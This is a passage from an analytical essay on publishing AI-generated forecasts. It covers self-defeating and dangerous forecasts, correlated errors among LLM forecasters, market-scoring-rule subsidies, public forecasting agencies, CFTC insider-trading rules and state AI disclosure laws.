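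Levmore suggests two ways around the problem. A forecaster can say what will happen with and without the precaution, as in the vaccination example. It can also show its skill by keeping forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, so that nobody can react to them. Sealing suits practice questions better than epidemics, where people need the warning.

Most self-defeating forecasts don't need to be secret, because the warning is usually meant to prevent the event. The case for secrecy is stronger when the forecast is that a bank will fail, since publishing it could start a run, but only until someone can rescue the bank. America's Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes how many banks it considers to be in trouble, but not their names. In May 2009, however, regulators published how much capital each of the 19 largest banks would need in a deep recession. The government had already promised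 to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise themselves, so depositors had less reason to run. A forecaster who expects a bank to fail should therefore tell the regulator first.

### Readers who attack and publishers who cheat

Some readers want the forecast in order to do harm. If police publish a forecast of burglaries, thieves can read it and strike somewhere else. The US Army had the same reason to keep its forecasts of insurgent attacks secret. But the police can publish each forecast once the night is over, which lets outsiders check its accuracy.

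The same reasoning doesn't justify hiding a forecast that a drought will cause a famine, since publishing the forecast won't change the drought. Armed groups might try to profit from the famine, but families and aid agencies have far more use for the warning.

The publisher can cheat too. The trader who bought 10,000 contracts and then published her honest forecast of 60% made about $550. If readers trust her and she publishes 70% instead, she can make up to $1,550.

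Readers can't detect an exaggerated forecast from one question, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. If a forecaster always says 70% when the true probability is 60%, readers need about 100 similar questions before the gap is twice its standard error. If she says 64%, they need about 600. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for cases like inflation, where the true probability moves part of the way towards the published one. If it moves a quarter of the way, her four-point exaggeration shrinks to three points, and readers need more than 1,000 questions to detect it.

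Readers can quickly check a forecast by comparing it with other publishers' forecasts. If three independent forecasters publish 60% and a fourth publishes 70%, readers can ask the fourth to explain the difference and to say whether it owns any contracts on the outcome.

#### Prediction as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, objects to the use of predictions to exert power, as well as to cheating. Kirkus Reviews' review of her 2026 book *Prophecy* quotes her claim that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". In Harford's article, she says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* (2026), she wants people to ask who controls predictions about jobs, healthcare and finance, and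 for what purpose.

The objection is strongest for forecasts about individuals. Suppose lenders share a model that predicts a woman will fail to repay a loan. They all refuse her, her business closes for lack of money, and the closure seems to confirm the prediction, though nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. Publishing the forecast would make this worse, because her landlord and customers would see it too. A forecast about a named private person should therefore stay confidential, but that person should be able to see and challenge it.

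The objection is weaker for forecasts about elections, prices or epidemics. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), another review, disputes the book's opening claim that statements about the future aren't factual. Many such statements can at least be scored later. A company that forecasts an election can influence it by publishing, but it can also keep the forecast private and use it to decide where to spend money, in which case nobody else can examine it. So for public events, Véliz's argument supports having several publishers and open records more than it supports secrecy.

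### When everyone consults the same model

Comparing publishers only works if they make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. When N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them removes as much error as averaging this many independent forecasters:

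N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Three models whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts (Spiro puts it at 1.3). Asking two more AI companies for a forecast would therefore have added little.

The figure probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro measures error as the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so luck counts as error too. Two forecasters who both correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models also dated from around 2024 and answered without searching for news, and the Metaculus crowd was far more accurate than any of them.

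Other tests also found that models' errors overlap. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of all ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone, at 70.2%. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so mixing models helped, but ten different models would still be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same company and between larger models. Better AI may therefore make forecasts more alike even when they are wrong.

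Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people. He compared forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions before and after ChatGPT's release. After he accounted for people moving towards the truth, their shift towards the AI's answers was small and not statistically significant. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Metaculus users are unusually careful. The models' bias across subjects resembled that of the human crowd before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned it from people. For example, both overestimated the chance of technological events.

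Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, explain how accurate AI could make a crowd less accurate. They study judgments about whether news stories are true, but the argument also applies to forecasts. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and each of 101 people, using her own information, is right 70% of the time. If they all see the AI's answer first, a rational person follows it even when her own information points the other way, because the AI is more reliable. The next person learns nothing from her choice and does the same, so all 101 agree and are right 80% of the time. If they had each written down their own view before seeing the AI's answer or anyone else's, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

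People don't behave quite like this. When Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment, the average person trusted the AI less than their own impression, but as much as three to six other people's judgments. A minority followed the AI at once. In simulations, the crowd kept more of its own information when different people saw different AI signals.

People who see an AI's forecast before making their own may copy it and leave out what they know. Asking for their forecasts first would preserve that knowledge without keeping the AI's forecast secret. If thousands of people privately ask the same chatbot about an election, their opinions will match, and an observer may mistake them for thousands of separate judgments. If the chatbot's forecast is public, the observer can see where the agreement may have come from.

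## What arrangements could make good forecasts public?

Someone has to pay for public forecasts and choose the questions, and on exchanges traders do both. An article in Asterisk (2026) by the head of FutureSearch estimates that sport accounts for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. Of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, the article classifies only 6,797 as potentially useful to anyone except the people betting. Trading in those markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 American election and has since fallen to about $466 million, so the boom in sports betting hasn't led to more trading in them.

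When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it ran weekly markets on covid cases and vaccinations, which averaged about $8,000 in trades each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, which they did. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the prices.

The alternatives differ in who pays and in what the owner of a good forecaster can still keep back.

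| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | What keeps forecasts honest | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised market | A sponsor | The sponsor | Traders lose money when they are wrong | Reasoning and system |
| Grant-funded open system | Donors | Staff and donors | Open code and a full scored record | Very little |
| Public agency | Taxpayers | Officials, within a legal mandate | Legal independence and a scored record | Confidential evidence |
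| Purchase for release | A government or donor | The buyer | Payment by accuracy, a ban on trading first | The system |
| Delayed release | The owner | The owner | Proof that nobody altered the forecasts | Forecasts while they are most valuable |
| Open model weights | The developer | Each user | Anyone can test the model | Training data and research tools |

### Paying for a better price

When a question interests a health ministry but no gamblers, a forecaster who wants to bet on it has nobody to trade against. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes an automatic market maker, paid for by a sponsor, that avoids this problem by always offering to trade.

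Hanson's market scoring rule builds on a rule that pays a forecaster b × ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to what actually happened. The sponsor chooses b, which traders call the market's liquidity. Hanson's rule lets anyone replace the current probability with her own, as long as she takes over the payment owed to the previous forecaster. If she raises it from p₀ to p₁, she receives b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), a negative number, if it doesn't.

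Suppose b is $400, the price is 50% and an AI system correctly puts the chance at 60%. Its owner moves the price to 60% by buying 162 contracts for $89, an average of 55 cents each. She makes $73 if the event happens and loses the $89 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, she averages a profit of 0.0201b, or about $8, per question. FutureSearch charged about $8 for a forecast, so a sponsor has to set b at about $400 before anyone has reason to buy one.

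Each new forecaster takes on the payment owed to the previous one, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last prices, no matter how many people trade in between. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2 (0.693b), which here is about $275.

A sponsor who keeps the market open until the result is known will usually lose her whole subsidy. People who read the news will push the price to 0% or 100% and collect about $270 for telling her what she would have learned anyway, while the early forecaster gets $8. She can avoid most of this loss by closing the market before the outcome becomes obvious. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests lowering b, the subsidy parameter, once important information becomes public. Its main point is that a trader's expected profit equals b times the amount of information the trader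 adds, so a sponsor should set b according to how much the question matters.

A sponsor needs a much larger subsidy when the starting price is close to the true probability. The table assumes that probability is 60% and that the forecast costs $8.

| Starting price | Average profit from correcting it | b needed to cover $8 | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0201b | $400 | $275 |
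| 55% | 0.0051b | $1,570 | $1,250 |
| 58% | 0.0008b | $9,700 | $8,400 |
| 59% | 0.0002b | $38,600 | $34,400 |

Halving the error takes roughly four times the subsidy. Subsidies can therefore buy a decent forecast on a neglected question cheaply, but removing the last few points of error is expensive, and that is where a secret system would have its advantage over public ones. The $400 figure also assumes that the owner knows in advance that the price is ten points off. If she finds such an error on only one question in four, and the other prices are right, b has to be about $1,600.

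Hanson notes that a sponsor minimises her expected cost by setting the market's starting price at her own best estimate. AI can give her that estimate for a few cents, so the subsidy pays only for improvements on a public forecast. But a good starting price is also more expensive to improve.

If the sponsor already knows who has a good forecaster, buying forecasts from them is cheaper than subsidizing a market. Forecasts on 1,000 questions would cost $8,000 at FutureSearch's price, while market subsidies could cost up to $275,000. A market is better when the sponsor doesn't know whom to trust or suspects that someone holds private information. It also resists tampering fairly well. A lobby that pushes the price from 60% to 90% in the $400 market loses $124 on average, and whoever pushes it back earns the same amount, so a trader has good reason to buy an $8 forecast and correct the price.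 Anyone who looks at the price before it is corrected will still be misled.

Hanson's rule is also useful for policy questions. A sponsor who pays for ten yes-or-no questions can let people bet on all 1,024 combinations of answers at no extra expected cost, provided b stays the same. People can then bet on what unemployment will be if a tax cut passes, without changing the odds that it will pass. But computing all the prices can be very hard, and a conditional price doesn't distinguish causation from correlation.

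American intelligence money has paid for two markets of this general kind, which Hanson (2016) compares in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013, had about 100 questions on foreign events at a time and about 300 users a month. It paid out $3,000 a month, apparently in total, regardless of accuracy. SciCast, which covered science and technology, aimed for about ten times as many questions and users without paying them. It closed in 2015.

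Both were short of human participants. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) describes a market scoring rule that works as a market maker when there are many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule when there is only one. A single AI system that checks every question each morning would therefore be enough to supply forecasts, though the public would get a number without an explanation.

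### Grants, and a funder that pulled back

A donor can also pay for the explanations behind forecasts. A nonprofit with no trading profits to protect can publish its code, its reasoning and every forecast it has made, including the bad ones. The computing needed to forecast 1,000 questions every week, at $8 each, would cost $416,000 a year. Most of the budget would go to people who write good questions, judge the outcomes, and get the forecasts to decision-makers.

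Donors have already spent far more than that on human forecasting. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramov criticised spending that includes tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute, millions a year for Metaculus, and millions more for Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and the toolmaker Sage.

The main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The fund had supported platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to get forecasts used in decisions about AI and biotechnology. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, applications for projects on AI and forecasting closed on 7 February, and less than three weeks later the organisation said it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer projects than it had announced. It still makes some forecasting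 grants through other programmes, including the one on advanced AI.

AI has made forecasts cheap, but cost was never the only problem. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. An open AI system could easily have as little effect at a lower price. For the Indian monsoon forecasts, by contrast, a ministry wanted to inform farmers, and the researchers built the system for that purpose. A grant could require a similar arrangement, with a named hospital network or aid agency agreeing at the outset to receive the forecasts.

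Grant-funded forecasters also depend on donors with strong views. A donor who worries about AI catastrophes will probably fund questions about them. Open code doesn't remove that influence, though readers can at least see which questions the staff chose. A nonprofit that relies on public information also won't match the forecasts of a firm that has satellite images or shipping data, unless its grant also pays for data.

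### A statistical office for the future

Governments already run agencies that publish budget forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office, which costs about $70 million a year, estimates what bills will do to the American deficit. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the government's official economic forecasts since 2010 and regularly reports on the errors in its earlier ones. The Dutch planning bureau, CPB, works out what the parties' election manifestos would cost. Politicians can dispute the figures but can't easily stop their publication.

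A forecasting agency covering a wider range of topics could work the same way, with a published list of questions, a fixed timetable and staff whom ministers can't overrule. It would estimate the odds of finishing a railway on time even if the transport minister would never ask for them.

Disease forecasting comes closest to this so far. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest since 2013, and during the pandemic it published a weekly combination of covid forecasts from dozens of outside teams. The combination was more reliable than nearly any single team's forecasts, but the forecasts of case numbers were inaccurate when trends changed direction, and the CDC stopped publishing them. The CDC opened a forecasting centre in 2022 with an initial $200 million. These programmes show that an agency can collect, score and publish other people's forecasts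 without building the best model itself.

Political independence is harder to maintain than accuracy. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak jobs figures, which described the past. An agency that published a 40% chance that the government would lose a court case, or a 15% chance that an ally would start a war, would regularly make enemies, and its staff might start to avoid such questions. The public would then see many forecasts about inflation but few about the government itself.

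Traders can also profit from seeing an official forecast before its release. In November 2025 the OBR's budget report became available online by mistake before the chancellor's speech, and the head of the office resigned within days. A forecasting agency would need strict rules about who sees its numbers early, and would have to ban those people from trading.

### Buying forecasts, or waiting for them

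A government can also buy a private forecast and publish it. France did this with an invention in 1839, when it gave Louis Daguerre a pension in return for his photographic process and made the process public. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to set the price. Firms would bid for a patent, and the government would usually pay the inventor somewhat more than the winning bid and release the invention. Occasionally it would let the winner buy the patent, so that firms have a reason to bid what it's worth to them.

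An auction works less well for forecasts, because bidders can't judge a forecast's value without seeing it and don't need to buy it once they have (Arrow's paradox). The seller can also trade on the forecast first and collect the public payment afterwards. A better contract would fix the questions before anyone forecasts them, pay by accuracy, cover every answer so that the seller can't keep back the best ones, and forbid the seller from trading until release. The ban would be hard to enforce, because a firm could pass its forecasts to a friendly fund.

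Owners lose much less by releasing forecasts after a delay than by releasing them immediately, and the public loses nothing. The Federal Reserve has long kept its staff's economic forecasts confidential for about five years and then published them. The published forecasts allowed the economists Christina Romer and David Romer to show in 2000 that the Fed's inflation forecasts had been considerably better than commercial ones, which nobody outside the Fed could have established without them.

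An AI company could do the same with a much shorter delay, and could prove that it hadn't edited the forecasts. On the day it makes its forecasts, it runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and posts the code. When it releases the file months later, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the company had changed a single digit, the codes wouldn't match. The company also has to publish its list of questions in advance. Otherwise it could post codes for ten different files and reveal only the most successful.

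How much the public loses when forecasts are released late depends on the question. A day's delay makes a forecast of tomorrow's interest-rate decision useless to traders but leaves a forecast of next year's harvest almost as useful. After six months, most forecasts are useful for checking accuracy but come too late to help people such as a family in a war zone. Owners also object to delayed release because old forecasts can reveal the method behind them. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues could predict most fund managers' trades from their past holdings.

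### Giving away the model

An open-weight model lets users choose what to forecast. A town council could ask about its own bridge, even if no sponsor would subsidise that question and no agency would publish a forecast on it. The developer can't change or withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded, and outsiders can test it on events that happened after its training ended.

The weights are only part of a forecasting system, however. The search tools, training questions and historical databases that Bridgewater and Mantic relied on matter as much, and a developer can release the weights while keeping these private. Users who set up the model differently will also get different forecasts. For a union and an employer to argue from the same forecast, somebody still has to run the model in a standard way and publish the results.

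The strongest objection to releasing a forecaster's weights is that a model good enough to forecast world events may also be good at other things, including cyberattacks, and nobody can recall the weights once they are out. A small model trained mainly to forecast carries less of this risk than a frontier model. Open weights would also make it easier for a criminal or a hostile government to forecast, with no company in a position to notice. A developer who opens its best forecaster also gives up the income from selling it, so without public money, developers will probably open only models whose income they can do without.

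### Rules for people who publish and trade

The law could try to make unwilling owners share their forecasts, but American law currently lets them keep their forecasts private. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees Kalshi and other exchanges for contracts on events, and its main anti-fraud rule is Rule 180.1. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule generally covers traders who deceptively misuse confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, but doesn't make a trader reveal what she knows.

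The statute behind the rule bars the commission from using these anti-fraud powers to make anyone disclose private information that might move a price, except where a statement would otherwise mislead, according to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026). A general duty to publish valuable forecasts would probably need a new law. Such a duty would also discourage people from making forecasts, for Grossman and Stiglitz's reason that nobody pays for a forecast that everyone gets free.

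#### Telling readers about a bet

A narrower rule would make people who publish forecasts say whether they have money on the outcome. American brokers already have to disclose an analyst's financial interest in a company in their research reports. It's much less clear that a startup has to do this when it posts a 70% chance of a ceasefire and owns 10,000 contracts that pay if one happens. Rule 180.1 bans misleading statements, but a disclosure rule would be easier to enforce, because proving that a 70% forecast was dishonest requires a long record, while checking for an undisclosed position only requires looking at the publisher's account.

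Disclosing conflicts of interest has a mixed record in experiments. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers advise other people on the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if those people guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure also lets rivals see what a firm is buying, though a rule could limit this by requiring only the direction of the bet and its rough size. A ban on selling for a few days after publication would remove more of the temptation to exaggerate than disclosure does.

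#### Insiders

Insider-trading rules can make public forecasts less accurate by keeping out people with private information. For example, an AI developer's employee who knows when the next model will come out makes the market price more accurate by betting on the date. In March 2026, while preparing possible new rules for prediction markets, the CFTC asked the public whether there is "some public interest utility" in letting better-informed people trade, and whether the answer depends on the event. The industry had grown quickly. Exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021, and about 1,600 in 2025.

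There are good reasons not to rely on insiders. Traders who expect to face insiders will offer worse prices or leave, so the market may lose more information than it gains. Insiders can also influence the event they bet on, which Levin and colleagues treat as a separate risk from the misuse of confidential information. Commenters on Abramov's post mentioned a soldier who bet on the capture of Venezuela's president while involved in it, an investigation into tampering with an airport thermometer that settled a bet, and death threats against a journalist whose accurate report cost some gamblers money.

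Existing insider trading law fits prediction markets awkwardly. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (Mealey's Emerging Securities Litigation, 2026) points out that the classical theory of insider trading rests on a company insider's duty to shareholders, and a contract on an election has no shareholders. The CFTC therefore has to show that the trader misused information she had a duty to protect. *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (de Silva, 2026) argues that Rule 180.1, which the CFTC finalised in 2011 and modelled on a rule for shares, isn't ready to police these markets. The ban is clearer for federal employees, members of Congress and judges, who may not use nonpublic information from their work to trade event contracts for personal gain, or pass it to someone who will.

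Some exchanges are stricter than the law. In February the CFTC's enforcement staff highlighted two cases in which participants had misused nonpublic information or committed fraud, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. The exchanges had handled both internally, and the staff said the commission would bring its own cases where appropriate. A final rule in November will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, and moves event contracts into the reporting system for futures from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier for regulators to spot insiders and large AI traders, but not necessarily for the public.

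Congress has mostly proposed rules for prediction markets without enacting them. PYMNTS's *Bill Introduced to Bar Insider Trading on Prediction Markets by Lawmakers* (2026) describes a Republican bill from June that would bar members of Congress from betting on public policy. Alfred (2026) reported in *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* that such bills had stalled by September, including safeguards that the exchanges themselves supported. In November, two Democrats proposed rewarding whistleblowers who report insider trading, according to Bulusu's *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading in prediction markets* (2026). On 2 December, Tupikova (2026) described in *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets* another bill that would cover the president and Supreme Court justices as well as Congress. Any of these bills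 that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

None of these bills would require the owner of a good forecaster to publish anything. A tax on trading wouldn't either, and Pavan and colleagues showed that such a tax usually can't correct both how people trade and how much they spend on information.

### What AI developers have to reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require large developers to publish some safety information. Neither law requires them to publish the figures that would most help outsiders forecast AI, such as the research speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic.

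Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The framework can help forecasters a little, because it shows which capabilities the company thinks are worth preparing for and what it has promised to do when a model reaches them. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so outsiders have somewhat more reason to believe what a company publishes.

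A company has to publish the report when it releases a model, so a company that keeps a model for its own use doesn't have to publish one. It does have to send California's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but those stay confidential. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and large-scale damage from things like weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company wouldn't have to report that it used a private model to forecast markets or plan its business. Companies can also redact trade secrets from what they publish, though they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why.

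New York's law is broadly similar, but requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to the state, and California will publish only anonymous, combined summaries each year, starting in 2027. These summaries could still help forecasters estimate the odds of a serious AI accident in the next year. To do that, forecasters need to know how often such accidents happen, and they now rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose.

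A legislature could ask for more, such as each large developer's estimate of its research speed-up, released after a year's delay. Companies would object, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence, that rivals could use the figure to decide how hard to race. The delay would make the figure much less useful to rivals, but also less useful to forecasters. By METR's estimate, a company that now makes progress at twice its earlier pace could have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace before anyone outside saw the figure.
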